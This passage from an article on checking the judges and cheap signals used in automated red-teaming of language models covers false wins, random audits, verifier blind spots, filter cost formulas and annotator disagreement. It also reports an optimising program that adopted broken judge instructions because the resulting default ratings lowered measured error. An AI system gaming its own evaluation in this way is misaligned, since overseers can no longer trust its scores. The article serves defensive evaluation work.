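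Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the second and third stages for each new version of the judge, and all four stages when switching to a different judge. Repeating the second stage by rescoring 4,324 replies with a new version of Jev cost only 14 cents and produced 29 confident misses, compared with 30 before.

#### Adapting the test to an attacker

A red team could count false wins in the same two ways, as a share of credited successes and as a share of all replies. It would also need the number of real successes, since an attacker that finds nothing has no false wins. Several runs with each signal would show whether gains on the signal come with more real successes. To calculate uncertainty, Lee and colleagues resampled whole requests instead of single replies, because replies to the same request tend to be alike. A red team should likewise resample whole families of related inputs.

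Jev made no confident false alarms on about 1,340 harmless replies from a fixed test set, which makes it look promising as an attacker's reward. But it accepted about a fifth of the bank's known false wins, which came from a real search.

### Auditing while the search runs

A check done before the search can go out of date as the search reaches new kinds of input. The team can't detect this from the signal alone and needs further labels to see how the signal now relates to harm.

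Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how far a system's estimate of its own error rate can be from the true rate. In their system, a small model answers maths questions, a second model checks each answer, and the small model trains on corrections to the answers that the checker rejects. The researchers had an answer key that the checker did not have access to. According to the checker, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong in every round, but the true figure varied between 14% and 32%. They trained the system only once, but random variation is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

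A small random audit would have exposed the checker's underestimate of the error rate. If 14% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 will include about 14 errors, rather than the 3 expected from the checker's figure. Red-teaming audits can also be small. With 50 labelled flags from early in a search and 50 from later, a fall in precision from 60% to 30% is about three standard errors, which is enough to justify stopping to investigate.

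Rajput and colleagues also found that the checker missed a larger share of wrong answers when the answering model was more capable. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and about half of those from the three largest, probably because the larger models' mistakes were more convincing. A judge that works well on a weak target model may therefore need to be rechecked on a stronger one. In a test on harder questions, a better checker accepted about 5% of wrong answers instead of 42%, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. Sending the rejected answers to an expensive model would have used up much of the saving.

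Random audits measure a problem much better than they fix it. In a simulation, auditing 40% of all items and training on the errors found reduced the final error rate only from 25% to 22%. Most of the audited items were ones the checker already handled correctly. Combining four checkers with unrelated blind spots reduced the error rate to 14%, but real checkers' blind spots probably overlap more.

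### Confirming the finds

The judge that confirms the finds should share as few mistakes as possible with the one that steered the search, but this is hard to arrange. Lee and colleagues found that of Jev's 30 confident misses, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If Jev's and Llama Guard 3's errors were unrelated, they would have shared about three of these misses. A second judge therefore adds less protection than you would expect from its accuracy, and people should still read a sample of what it confirms.

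A simple rule can prevent some failures. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the instructions with a placeholder, which made the judge's output unreadable, so the software recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the judge's real scores were, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program adopted the broken instructions. A rule that rejects unreadable output would have prevented this.

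Wahi recommends that such rules override the judge's approval, that no component both propose and apply a change, and that some test cases stay hidden from the optimising program. Another safeguard is a canary case, a test that a system can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score reveals cheating. Wahi's evidence is a field report without a controlled comparison, but it describes failures that actually occurred, and the safeguards take little effort to add.

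A red team could check its signal for false positives by running the search against a stand-in for the target model that returns only recorded harmless replies. Any success the search reports is then false. The recordings should include long, garbled and off-topic replies, because the test is too easy to pass with plain refusals alone.

### When a filter saves money

A cheap signal can also decide which replies get a careful judgement. A filter saves judgements, but it also misses harmful replies, so the search has to generate more replies for each real find. Suppose that 1% of replies are harmful and that the signal costs 0.01 of a careful judgement, with a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.2. If generating a reply costs g judgements, the cost of each real find is:

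| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies generated | 100 | 200 |
| Cost of generating them | 100g | 200g |
| Cost of the signal | 0 | 2 |
| Careful judgements | 100 | 5 |
| Total cost | 100g + 100 | 200g + 7 |

The filter saves money only if 200g + 7 is less than 100g + 100, so generating a reply has to cost less than 0.93 of a judgement. In general, with harmful share b, recall r, precision P and signal cost s, the limit is

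g < (r − s − b × r / P) / (1 − r)

Recall matters much more than precision in this example. Increasing recall to 0.9 raises the limit from 0.93 to 8.45, while cutting precision to 0.05 lowers it only to 0.78.

When people make the careful judgements, generating a reply usually costs far less than judging it. If a reply costs 1% as much as a judgement, the filter reduces the cost per find from 101 judgements to 9. Generation may cost more than judging when the judge is a small classifier and the target is an agent that works for several minutes on each attempt. The team should then judge every reply, because the filter would discard successes that were expensive to generate and save very little on judging.

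Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, studied filters for a different purpose, detecting dangerous requests to a deployed model. They calculate the cost per request as

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

where f is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. Generation doesn't appear in this formula because users send the requests anyway. With a probe of the model's internal activations as the first stage, the cost fell more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy on a fixed test set. But the researchers had not tested attacks aimed at the probe, and they warn that a request that fools it never reaches the stronger classifier.

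The cost calculation for a search also assumes that the filter misses harmful replies at random. If the filter always misses one kind of harm, generating more replies won't help it find that harm, and only an audit of unflagged replies can reveal what it misses.

### When people disagree about harm

All these checks use human labels as the standard, and people often disagree about what is harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs of requests and replies. They agreed on 92.6% of them, but one called 161 replies harmful and the other 103. These figures imply that they agreed on only 93 harmful replies. A judge that matched the first person's labels exactly would have a precision of 58% by the second person's labels.

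Published labels have similar problems. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, and 27.5% of the new labels differed from the originals. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels on 10% to 20% of samples, and suggests that people would disagree more.

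Some labels may not reflect a settled opinion. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They argue for keeping human feedback but testing it first, for example by asking people about the same item again or changing the wording. These tests won't catch someone who always interprets "harmful" differently from everyone else, because that person's answers will be consistent.

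Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Some replies have more than one reasonable label, and a forced yes/no choice conceals this. Suppose human raters and a judge would both accept either answer, but when forced to choose, the raters usually pick "yes" and the judge usually picks "no". The judge will look inaccurate even though it agrees with the raters about which answers are reasonable. In a test of five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows several reasonable answers. Prediction-powered estimates don't avoid the problem, because they correct the signal toward the same disputed labels.

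Guerdan and colleagues instead suggest letting people select every label they consider reasonable. Testers can then report a range of success rates by counting the ambiguous replies first as harmless and then as harmful. Wan and colleagues present their own labels as one explicit reference, not as the truth. A success rate based on such labels measures harm under a stated criterion, and readers who prefer another criterion can relabel the replies if the researchers publish them.

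Comparisons may also be more stable than absolute rates. In the pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, changing the judge changed the measured rates far more than it changed the differences between conditions. This won't always hold, since labellers may disagree more about one attack's replies than another's. Testers can check by recalculating the comparison with each person's labels. If the ranking of two attacks changes from one labeller to another, the data don't support a ranking.

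Disagreement on this scale is too small to explain the errors of the worst signals. Reasonable people can disagree about whether vague or incomplete instructions count as a success, but they would rarely disagree about a reply that only translates the request back into English. Phrase matching counts such a reply as a success.
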